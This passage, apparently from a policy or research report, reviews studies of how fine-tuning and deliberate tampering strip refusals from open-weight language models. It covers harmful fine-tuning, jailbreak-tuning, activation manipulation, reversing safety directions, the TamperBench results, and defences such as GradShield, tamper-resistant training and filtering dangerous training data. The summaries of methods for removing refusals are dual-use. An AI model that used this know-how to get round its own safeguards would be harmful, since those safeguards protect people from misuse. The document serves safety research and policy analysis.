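A developer can only check for this loss with a test that gives roughly the same result when repeated, and Fraser and colleagues examined whether the tests do. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, on Dolly and on an equally large sample of Alpaca, both without safety-related questions. They ran each recipe five times and changed only the random seed, which governs chance elements such as the order of the examples. Then they tested every saved version on the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark.

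Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, but the amount depended partly on the random seed. After four passes through Dolly, a Llama model might carry out 73% or 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests between models that a developer would regard as identical. Even a single model could be inconsistent. When asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama scolded the user on one occasion and produced racist insults on another.

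The choice of judge seems to matter too. Three teams tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HEx-PHI requests before training it further. Guo's team measured a compliance rate of 6.2% with GPT-4o mini as the judge, while Zhang's team measured 1.5% with a classifier built for a different benchmark. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, measured 0.3%.

Paramkusham found an error in his own scoring program, which recognised refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", typed with a straight apostrophe. When a model used a curly apostrophe, the program missed the phrase and counted the refusal as compliance. This inflated the measured compliance rate for Llama 3.2 1B several-fold and made it look as if the model's safety had collapsed. He corrected the error and published an account of it, which most developers would not do for an internal test.

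Fraser and colleagues recommend repeating both the training and the test. This is sound advice, but the repetition multiplies the cost, and many of the companies that would have to pay are small.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

The damage that fine-tuning does to a model's safety seems to come mainly from whatever in the data is new to the model, rather than from the process itself. Fraser's team had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then trained it on those answers. Harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers, and after one pass through the Dolly questions the model was safer than before fine-tuning.

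Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suspected that the similarity between the new data and the original safety data also matters. They began with a Llama-2 model that had no safety training, then trained some copies on the safety examples most similar to a later task and others on the least similar. They then trained every copy on the task itself, which was either Alpaca or a set of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries. The chat summaries are the closest match in these experiments to SoftCo's product.

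Copies with the most similar safety examples did worse. With 5,000 safety examples, their harmfulness score was 44.7% after Alpaca, against 39.7% for the least similar, and 39.0% after the chat summaries, against 35.7%. The paper's main figure of 10.33 points appears to come from a version of the experiment in which the team also mixed safety examples into the later training. Without that, the gaps on harmless tasks were about 3 to 7 points, less than the nine-point difference that Fraser's team got by changing the seed (in a different model, on a different test). The amount of safety data had a clearer effect. Copies that received the full set of about 7,700 examples scored 32.3% after Alpaca and 29.7% after the chat summaries.

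In the same experiments, Hsiung's team picked 100 harmless list-style questions from Alpaca and used them to train a copy that had full safety training. Its harmfulness score rose from 3.3% to 69.7%, compared with 64.0% after training on 100 openly harmful examples. Perhaps lists have this effect because step-by-step instructions for something dangerous are usually lists too, though that is a guess.

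*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations for why refusals are more fragile than the rest of what a model has learned. One is that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. A model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on those before it. If an answer opens with "I'm sorry", the rest will usually be a refusal, so refusal training can succeed by changing little more than the opening. The answers in ordinary fine-tuning data get straight to the point, and a model trained on them learns to do the same.

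A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. The model gives each possible opening of its response a score. If the only two options are an apology and a helpful opening, the odds of the apology are e^d to 1, where d is the apology's score minus the helpful opening's. When d is 3, the odds are about 20 to 1 and the model refuses 95% of the time. If fine-tuning then shifts the scores by 4 in favour of the helpful opening, d falls to −1 and the model refuses 27% of the time, even if nothing else in it has changed.

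Guo's team tested the idea by making fine-tuned models begin every answer with an apology. The compliance rate on harmful requests fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model trained on 10,000 refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one trained on only 256. Adding an apology does not teach a model about harm, so these models must have kept much of their ability to recognise harmful requests. But the second model still carried out about a third of the requests after apologising, so the opening words do not fully determine whether a model complies.

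The main rival explanation is that new training overwrites the features that support refusal. Zhang's team compared the weight changes that would strengthen refusals with those that would improve maths or coding, and found that they mostly conflicted. The refusal changes were also much more concentrated. In Llama, ten directions accounted for 85% of the refusal changes, compared with 45% of the maths changes and 35% of the coding changes. If refusal depends on so few directions, training that affects many will probably disturb some of them.

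Guo's results indicate that a model can lose its refusals even when its training data conflicts little with safety, though more conflict makes the loss worse. The team ranked Alpaca examples by how much they conflicted with safety and trained Llama on the 100 that conflicted least. The compliance rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. Inside the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance grew faster and overtook it. Copying the activity of the final layer from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original's lean towards refusal.

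Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, report something similar in published models for medicine, law and finance. They computed the original model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. Strengthening that direction in the customised models restored refusals. In the medical model they examined most closely, this worked better than strengthening the model's own refusal direction.

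After fine-tuning, a model appears still able to recognise a harmful request, but recognising it no longer leads the model to refuse. That would explain why so few safety examples are needed to repair it. In Guo's models, ten safety examples brought the compliance rate back to 0% after training on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Guo's team tested only two families of mid-sized models, so it is unknown whether the largest models behave the same way.

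### Changes that leave the weights alone

SoftCo could also customise Matrix-1 without training it further, for example by changing its settings, offering the app in another language or connecting the model to a customer's documents. The refusal training would still be intact, but it might not be effective under the new conditions.

Temperature is a common setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Fraser's team tested each model at temperatures of zero and 0.7. The Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 in every comparison, though the ranges overlapped, and the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Formatting can also matter. The medical version of Llama-2 that Chhabra's team tested refused all 100 harmful requests under ordinary conditions. It complied 1.4% of the time when the researchers deliberately varied the settings that control word choice,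 and 18.4% of the time when they also left out the standard markers around the user's message. A small company that connects an open-weight model to its own software could leave those markers out by mistake.

The effect of language is harder to assess from these experiments. Fraser's team tested only in English, but cites research showing that a model's safety can vary considerably between languages. The Japanese medical models did worse than their originals, but they had also been trained further, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to language.

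Benchmark results may not carry over to apps that give the model documents or tools. HEx-PHI and SORRY-Bench consist mostly of short, standalone requests, whereas SoftCo's app would send the model the transcript of an hour-long meeting. A model could decline all 440 requests in SORRY-Bench and still mishandle the same material halfway through a transcript. If the app could also send emails or edit personnel files, the model could take harmful actions as well as give bad answers. Han and Takahashi's test comes a little closer to these conditions, since it includes 251 attempts at prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model processes. But their safety score combines these with ordinary harmful requests, so SoftCo couldn't use it to judge how well a model handles hidden instructions in particular.

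### Defences in a fine-tuning service

A company that fine-tunes its hosted model for customers can see the data, control the training and test the result before anyone uses it. Fraser's team used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the same harmless data and, unlike the open-weight models, it became less harmful than the original. The service's log recorded a safety evaluation, but the researchers couldn't tell what else OpenAI had done. Partway through the experiment, OpenAI warned them that their account had generated political campaign material, which its terms forbid. The benchmark's questions about political persuasion almost certainly triggered the warning. The researchers couldn't resolve the matter in time and dropped ten questions, so monitoring that protects the public also hindered safety research.

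Work published in 2026 describes defences that a service like this could run. In *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the provider first trains the model on the customer's data and tests it. If the model passes, the customer gets it, with almost no extra computing time. If it fails, the provider scores each training example by whether learning from it would make the model more likely to answer a harmful request with "Sure" than with "I", the usual first word of a refusal. The provider then removes the worst examples and trains again. Scoring takes about as long as one pass through the data, which adds 25% to a typical job of four passes. If repeated filtering fails, the provider rejects the job.

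Screening training examples by their effect on the model works better than screening them by their wording. Hu's team added 100 examples to the training data that contained nothing openly harmful but taught the model a new, obedient identity. The compliance rate reached 75% with no defence. It fell to 29% with OpenAI's moderation filter, which looks for harmful content, and to 1% with GradShield, which judges examples by their effect. But these tests all involved some manipulative or harmful examples. If nearly any 100 examples from Alpaca can do the damage, as Guo's results suggest, removing the worst ones may help less. Screening is also limited because examples that look harmless individually can still weaken a model together.

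Other defences limit how the model can change. Zhang's method checks every update against a single safety example, a question about bypassing safety checks paired with a polite refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two weights, that the safety example would change the weights by (0, 1) and the maths data would change them by (3, −1). The second numbers have opposite signs, so the maths update would weaken refusals. The method removes the conflicting part and applies (3, 0), which keeps most of the maths update. Goel's softer method penalises the model for departing from the original's behaviour, more heavily when a separate risk detector gives the current examples a high score. Five models trained on purely harmful data with this defence had compliance rates between 1.7% and 9.1%, compared with about 97% without it.

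The table shows what several defences did to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The teams used different tests, so the rates are comparable only within a row.

| Defence | Training data | Compliance rate without and with the defence | Other performance without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening examples (Hu and colleagues) | 1,000 dialogue summaries plus 100 harmful examples | 98%, 1% | Summary score: 0.53, 0.53 |
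| Removing conflicting updates (Zhang and colleagues) | School maths | 7.6%, 0% | Correct answers: 84.9%, 84.7% |
| Removing conflicting updates (Zhang and colleagues) | Database queries | 28.5%, 0% | Match with the correct query: 0.983, 0.980 |
| LoRA (Guo and colleagues) | 100 general instructions | 75.4%, 2.4% | General knowledge: 55.0%, 68.2% |
| LoRA (Guo and colleagues) | 5,000 general instructions | 71.2%, 44.8% | General knowledge: 28.0%, 65.3% |

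Performance drops very little in these tests. But the two 0% results in Zhang's rows are lower than the original model's 1.5%, and a test made up of harmful requests can't show whether the model now also declines more harmless ones.

The evidence on mixing safety examples into the customer's data is less consistent. When Hsiung's team made safety examples 3% of the training data, the harmfulness score after training on chat summaries fell from 29.7% to 2.7% with no loss in summary quality, but after training on Alpaca it fell only from 32.3% to 21.7%. When Paramkusham mixed in safety text, the compliance rate rose by 9.6 points on average. The choice of examples may explain the difference. Paramkusham used the preferred replies from a public collection of conversations, which aren't necessarily refusals, while the safety data in Guo's experiments paired harmful requests with explicit refusals.

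Someone has to apply these methods. OpenAI can run a defence on every fine-tuning job, even if the customer does not know of the problem, and can withhold a model that fails testing. If SoftCo downloads an open-weight model and trains it on its own machines, SoftCo has to know that harmless data can weaken refusals, choose a defence and pay for the tests. It could do this because the methods are public. The foundation model developer can recommend them but cannot check whether SoftCo uses them.

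Developers who took no precautions while customising a model can still repair its safety afterwards. Han and Takahashi extract a safety direction from the original model once and package it as a small add-on for any customised version. In the Llama family, the add-on raised the safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the models had lost, with little change in over-refusal or general ability. In the Qwen family, safety also improved, but over-refusal rose more and general ability fell more. A developer can remove the add-on as easily as attach it, and reversing the technique is a known way to remove refusals deliberately.

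### From refusal scores to harm

A refusal score is useful for comparison. If SoftCo runs the same test several times before and after training and the compliance rate jumps, its model has lost protection. The size of the jump is a much weaker guide to how many people will be harmed, or how badly.

SORRY-Bench's compliance score doesn't measure how harmful an answer is. Fraser's team asked fine-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral for insults to use against a mother-in-law at Easter dinner. Llama answered with a vague remark about the economy, and Mistral with a string of crude abuse. SORRY-Bench counted both as compliance, but a separate tool that rates offensiveness from 0 to 1 gave them 0.040 and 0.899. Compliance and harm can also differ for more dangerous requests, because a small model may agree to write malicious code but produce something that doesn't work. The score also leaves out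 how many users would make such a request, and whether a filter in the finished product would catch the answer.

A good refusal score can also mislead. Fraser and colleagues point out that a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Refusal tests would not detect factual mistakes, such as a false warning in a care record.

Paramkusham's other measurement, accuracy on TruthfulQA, comes closer to detecting them. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that models often answer fluently but falsely. Gemma-2 2B's score fell by 5.6 to 6.9 points after training on health care and finance, while Llama 3.2 1B's rose by about 2 points after training on law and finance. For a tool that writes care records, such a fall in accuracy could matter more than a slightly higher compliance rate. But TruthfulQA consists of general questions and doesn't test whether a summary matches a conversation, so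 SoftCo would still have to compare its notes with its recordings.

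## Experiments on deliberate removal and on durable safeguards

Unlike a company such as SoftCo, someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can choose training data for that purpose, try again when an attempt fails and stop once the model complies. If the weights are public, the foundation model developer can rely only on protections in the weights that survive these attempts.

Developers can try to build durable safeguards by training refusals that are harder to undo, or by keeping dangerous material out of the training data so that the model can give less help with causing harm if someone removes its refusals. Both approaches have now gone through serious testing, and filtering the training data has worked much better, though only for some kinds of harm.

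### How TamperBench tests a model

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and were small by current standards, with at most about 8 billion weights. Some had been trained only to continue text, and others had also been trained to follow instructions. Five were copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other research teams had hardened against attack.

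Two of the nine kinds of tampering imitate accidents by fine-tuning the model on harmless passages from books, one by changing every weight and the other with LoRA. Six train the model on harmful examples. Of these, one changes every weight, one uses LoRA, one uses French translations, and three use jailbreak-tuning, which attaches the examples to a particular framing so that the model learns to obey whenever that framing appears. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and manipulates the model's internal activity while it answers.

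The team measured harm with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic judge. A refusal scores 0. If the model answers, the judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The score is the sum of the two ratings, minus 2, divided by 8. An answer rated 4 and 3 scores 5/8, or about 0.63, and only a highly specific and convincing answer scores 1. A plain compliance rate counts a vague remark and a string of crude abuse equally, but StrongREJECT gives them very different scores.

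For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, the researchers made 40 attempts with different settings and kept the most harmful result. They discarded any attempt that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10% of its starting value. For example, a model that began at 45% had to score at least 40.5% afterward.

This condition makes the test more realistic, because careless tampering can badly damage a model. Without it, the search produced a version of Qwen3-8B that obeyed harmful requests but scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Such a model looks dangerous on a harmfulness test but would probably give bad advice to someone planning a crime.

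### What tampering did to the 21 models

All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights had worst-case scores from 0.86 to 0.90. Each score is an average over many requests, so a score of 0.74 could come from a model that answers nearly every request fairly well or from one that answers three-quarters of them perfectly.

One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging method for 14 of the 21 models, with a mean score of 0.84. But ordinary training on harmful examples reached 0.82 when it changed every weight and 0.81 with LoRA, and the weakest of the harmful fine-tuning methods reached 0.76. A developer that blocked one of these methods would gain little while the others remained.

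Fine-tuning on harmless data did less damage. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after training on the book passages, compared with 0.85 after the malicious methods. The 0.35 is closer to an estimate of how badly an accident could go, and it overstates what an ordinary company would see, because the researchers searched for the settings that did the most harm, while a company would look for the settings that did its job best.

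Safety training before release made little difference to how harmful models were after tampering. In the Qwen3 family, models trained further after the raw stage ended up somewhat less harmful than the raw versions. At 4 billion weights, the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering was 0.76 for the trained model and 0.84 for the raw one. In the Llama family, the trained models ended up more harmful than the raw ones, apparently because instruction training had taught them to write better answers and they kept this skill after losing their refusals. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 even before tampering, so it had weaker safeguards to remove.

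The smallest models seemed to resist tampering better only because they were less capable. After malicious tampering, the raw Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights refused about as often as the one with 8 billion. It scored lower for harmfulness, 0.76 against 0.84, mainly because its harmful answers were vaguer and less persuasive.

That finding and a short follow-up both suggest that larger models could be worse. After harmful fine-tuning by Hossain's team, the 70-billion-weight Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-weight counterpart. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. The team tried only one method on the 70B model and two on the 32B model, and the second method did not give the larger Qwen a higher score than the smaller one. Still, the results show that size alone does not protect a model in this range.

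### The price of tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training changes safety training so that later changes to the weights do less damage. The best-known method, TAR, simulates attacks during training and rewards the model for withstanding them. In the benchmark, the published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct was the only hardened model whose worst case clearly improved. Its worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88.

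The improvement came with a large loss of general ability. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. Part of the gap arose because the TAR model often failed to follow instructions and wrote out an answer instead of giving a letter, but a more lenient grader raised its score only to 0.24. The safeguard can protect people only if companies use the model, and a company choosing one for meeting notes or customer service would have no reason to pick this one.

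TAR made refusals last longer. After malicious tampering, the model still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended version. The advantage was much larger when a second automatic judge scored the answers, with TAR averaging 0.41 after malicious tampering and the undefended version 0.76 (lower is better).

Hossain's team also rebuilt seven published defences, including TAR, and applied each to three models. On two of the models, four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended score. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, about what guessing would score on ten-option questions. Average harmfulness after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70. With CTRL, ordinary training on the same data caused the same collapse, so the data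 or the settings may be the cause. The rebuilt TAR helped slightly on one model and had no effect on the other two.

### Why defences look stronger in their own papers

Most of these methods come from papers that reported success. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe a persistent gap between such reports and the results other teams get. Papers that propose a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best result that Casper and colleagues know of is resistance to several hundred training steps, and many defences fail within dozens of steps.

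Different units may explain some of the gap. A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually based on a batch of several examples. If the batch holds 16 examples, then 8,000 examples make 500 steps, so surviving thousands of examples and surviving several hundred steps could be the same result. But Hossain and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the same survey, give both figures in steps, which would make the gap real and large. Papers in this field count examples, steps, words or computing time, and that alone often makes comparisons between them unsafe.

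Harmful fine-tuning attacks also vary in speed, length, algorithm and data, and a defence that stops one combination may fail against another. Casper and colleagues point out that methods which train a model against simulated attacks use only a narrow class of them. People who design a defence naturally test it against the threat they had in mind, and they have less reason than an outsider to keep looking for weaknesses once it passes.

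An experiment by Hossain's team shows how much the results depend on the choice of attack. The team adjusted two defences, one of them a version of TAR, to withstand a deliberately weak attack, which was short and used data that was only 2% harmful. Under this attack, the Booster defence cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. The team then attacked all the defended models at full strength, and every one scored at least 0.82. A paper that reported only the weak attack could truthfully call Booster a success.

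Defending against the weak attack is still useful because it resembles what happens when a customer slips a few harmful examples into a large file for a developer's fine-tuning service, where the developer controls the length of the training. A defence like Booster might therefore help protect a hosted model, even though it fails for the open weights it was meant to protect.

Several hundred fine-tuning steps are also a low barrier in absolute terms. Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they doubt that anyone yet knows how to build enough resistance to seriously obstruct misuse. They say the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome, since enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard.

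### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusal training changes how a model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous virus may still know how, which would account for why so little further training is needed to bring the information out. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues that suppressing knowledge after training could plausibly work only when people use the model through an interface its developer monitors. If the model had never learned how to culture the virus, an attacker would have to teach it.

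EleutherAI tested this idea with the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models were identical except that some were trained without biology text that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The filter had two stages. The first used a list of technical terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A simple program searched the training data for these terms and approved any document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could examine the rest. For example, a text about a philosopher passes the first stage. Advice on covering a cough may mention pathogens and go to the classifier,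 which should approve it but reject instructions for creating a pathogen.

The team trained one set of models with a strong filter that skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there. The team also trained an unfiltered model for comparison. All the models trained on the same amount of text, and filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

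To avoid asking a model to design a weapon, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a harder version that never showed the options side by side.

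On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance, but their general knowledge and common sense were as good as the unfiltered model's. The team then tried to teach them the missing subject, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (short pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training.

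Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia text, a harmless form of customisation, also did not restore the missing biology knowledge. The same training quickly undid circuit-breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. A company like SoftCo could therefore customise a filtered model without accidentally giving it this knowledge, though the customisation might still weaken the model's refusals on every other subject.

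### What filtering leaves open

The filtered models could still use harmful information supplied with a question. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each question with and without the summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Adding circuit-breaking made them worse at using the summaries, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

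An app that connects a model to a search engine regularly supplies it with documents. If the documents are easy to find, the person could read them without a model, so the model may add little. But it might still help a novice choose between sources or understand them. Casper and colleagues observe that experts search the web in their own field better than novices do. They say the same might be true of models, though nobody had tested this on large ones. O'Brien's team sees an advantage in a hosted model's weakness to supplied documents, because a developer could give trusted biologists a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

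The team also added documents with false information about the subject to the training data. This didn't help, and further training on these documents often improved the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents, which still used the language of biology, taught the models to guess better on the test.

The evidence for filtering comes from one subject and one size of model. The models handled only text and had not been trained as chatbots. The test measured factual knowledge, but making a weapon would also take practical skill. Manipulating the models' internal activity worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version of the test, though not on the harder version.

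In the version of their paper published in 2026, O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much training, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more at little extra cost. They put more weight on the difficulty of getting the data. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble than this harmless substitute. Nobody has established how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

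In the experiment, the filtered models learned the subject much more slowly than the others over the training the team tried. In a University of Oxford news item, Casper made a stronger claim than this result supports, saying that the filtered model had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training.

### Filtering in commercial models

Two developers have reported on filtering in much larger models, and neither got results as clean as those in *Deep Ignorance*.

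OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It had filtered the training data for harmful content, especially on hazardous biology, and roughly halved several collections of biology text. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested whether the halving had made a difference. The researchers gave the same training to stop refusing to gpt-oss and to OpenAI's o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose training data had kept the biology text. The two models did about equally well on biology.

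The simplest explanation is that halving the relevant documents leaves enough to learn from. If 40 documents explain a technique, a model trained on 20 of them can still learn it. O'Brien's team instead tried to delete every document on its subject and accepted the loss of many harmless ones. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can prevent a model from gaining technical abilities, but that the result may depend on how a developer does it. They add that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered, which makes the results hard to compare.

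Moonshot, a Chinese developer, went further in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion weights. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material on cyberattacks from its training data and practice tasks while trying to preserve general programming skill. It said it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It then published the weights on 4 November.

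Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a similar version that had not gone through the removal. In a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unrestricted version scored 90.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. The released model still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot acknowledged that the released model could find security flaws, but said it was less able to do so than other advanced models already available, as ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports.

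A loss of 9.5 points out of 90.5 leaves the model far above the near-chance scores of O'Brien's models. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes removal in two phases, a middle stage of training and the later stage of practice tasks. If earlier data still contained the material, the model could have learned much of it there. Hacking is also harder to separate from useful work than biology is from philosophy. A programmer who repairs a security flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it, and a model that writes good code has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

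The 81.0% figure describes the model as Moonshot released it. It doesn't measure how much of the lost ability returns when somebody fine-tunes the model on hacking material, which matters more for a downloadable model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK AI Security Institute tested the earlier Kimi K3 and warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create an irreversible risk of misuse. Moonshot, by contrast, argues that open models let more organisations inspect and repair their own software. Both claims are plausible, and a 9.5-point drop gives little reason to favour either.

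### Testing for the worst case

A developer that expects its safeguards to fail can still find out what its model could do without them. Most developers test only the model they release, and if that model refuses, they learn little about its capabilities.

Wallace's team therefore attacked gpt-oss before OpenAI released it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first retrained the model to comply with unsafe requests, after which it refused almost none and kept its general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks.

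On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model outscored the human experts OpenAI used for comparison. A regulator or customer who saw only the released model's score would have badly misjudged what the weights contained. The retrained model still did worse than the experts on other tests, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

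The team compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, OpenAI's strongest hosted reasoning model at the time. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two scored about the same, and gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. The retrained model was weaker than o3 at cyberattacks overall.

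On its internal scale, OpenAI rates a model "High" risk if it would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, for example by giving novices real help in making a known biological threat. Since o3 fell below that level, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed, even though the attackers had used OpenAI's own advanced training methods.

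OpenAI also asked in the model card whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models in general. It found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well. Wallace's team had not given the other models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

Comparing a model with its rivals is a reasonable way to estimate how much danger a release adds, but a weak standard for responsibility. If every developer may slightly exceed the most capable open model, the acceptable level rises with each release. Moonshot's aim of staying behind the frontier has the same problem when the frontier advances. Under the UN's Guiding Principles, the question is whether a company made a harm easier to commit, and the existence of another supplier doesn't fully answer it.

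OpenAI also judged its own product against its own threshold, and the paper covers only biology and cyberattacks. But OpenAI published its method, its results and a description of the attacker it assumed, so outsiders can dispute them. Casper and colleagues looked for similar evidence in the documents that accompany popular open-weight models. They chose the most-downloaded 2025 release from each of ten leading developers and added image and video models that people commonly use to make deepfakes. Only gpt-oss came with tests of what tampering could do, and none of the documents mentioned tamper-resistant training.

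Selection of training data was more common. Six of the ten developers of widely downloaded models mentioned it as a safety measure, sometimes in a sentence or two. Among developers of image and video models, only those of FLUX and Wan2.x did. The survey, which used download figures from October 2025, covers what developers disclosed, and Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have taken a precaution without writing about it. A downstream developer who relies on the documentation can't tell an unreported precaution from a missing one.

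### Which harms each approach could prevent

Refusal training covers the widest range of harms. A developer can use similar methods to teach a model to refuse to write threats or racist abuse, give out private addresses or explain how to make weapons. This helps against people who use the model unmodified, but the tampering experiments show that someone with the weights can remove the refusals on any subject without making the model much less useful.

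Leaving material out of the training data protects against fewer things. O'Brien's team compared its results with other researchers' attempts to filter out toxic text. Models trained on the filtered text were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones, and the one that the team attacked with fine-tuning was not consistently more resistant. The team suspects that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the documents, so a model not trained on those documents lacks the facts. Being rude or obedient requires no particular fact, and a model can learn it quickly from its general command of language. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results.

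It also has an awkward consequence for human rights, since many common abuses depend on ordinary abilities. The table applies the distinction to several harms. All entries except those on biology and cyberattacks extend the hypothesis to cases that these experiments did not test.

| Harm | Rights most at stake | What the model needs | What leaving data out could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Life, health | Specialised facts | A good deal, unless the user supplies the documents |
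| Cyberattack on a hospital or bank | Privacy, health | Skills that overlap with ordinary programming | Something, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Disclosure of a private person's address | Privacy, security | A specific fact about that person | Probably a good deal, unless the app can search for it |
| Threats and harassment | Security, non-discrimination | Ordinary command of language | Little |
| Biased screening of job applicants | Non-discrimination, work | Ordinary reading and sorting | Little by removing single topics |
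| Fake intimate images | Privacy, dignity | The ability to depict faces and bodies | Perhaps something, if the developer removes sexual images |

Personal information is the most promising candidate for filtering outside the dangerous sciences. A home address is a precise fact that usually appears in few documents. The filter would have to recognise personal details in general, since nobody can list every address in advance. If SoftCo's app gives the model access to customer files, the protection no longer helps, as with the biology summaries.

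It is harder to say how well filtering works against fake intimate images. An image model that has seen no sexual material should be worse at producing it, and BSR recommends keeping sexual material apart from pictures of children. But a useful model must still be able to depict faces and bodies, and somebody with the weights can add the missing images through further training. O'Brien's team counts mainly on the cost of collecting rare and dangerous data to hinder such training, but that obstacle is largely absent here because pictures of naked adults are plentiful. Filtering may therefore prevent some casual misuse of the original model but do much less against people who modify it.

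It is hard to see what a developer could leave out of the training data to prevent harassment. A model that can write a firm letter of complaint can also write a cruel one, and any text that teaches it how people feel about insults also teaches it how to insult them. Developers therefore have to rely on refusals, and TamperBench shows how easily these can be removed once the weights are public. The model may not write anything that an angry person couldn't write alone, but it can produce a thousand personal messages in the time that person needs for one.

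Most of these methods do not apply to biased screening, for a different reason. When an employer asks a model to rank applicants, the request looks harmless, so the model would rarely refuse it, and removing refusals changes nothing. The bias comes from patterns spread throughout the training data. A developer could try to balance those patterns but could not find them with a list of forbidden terms.

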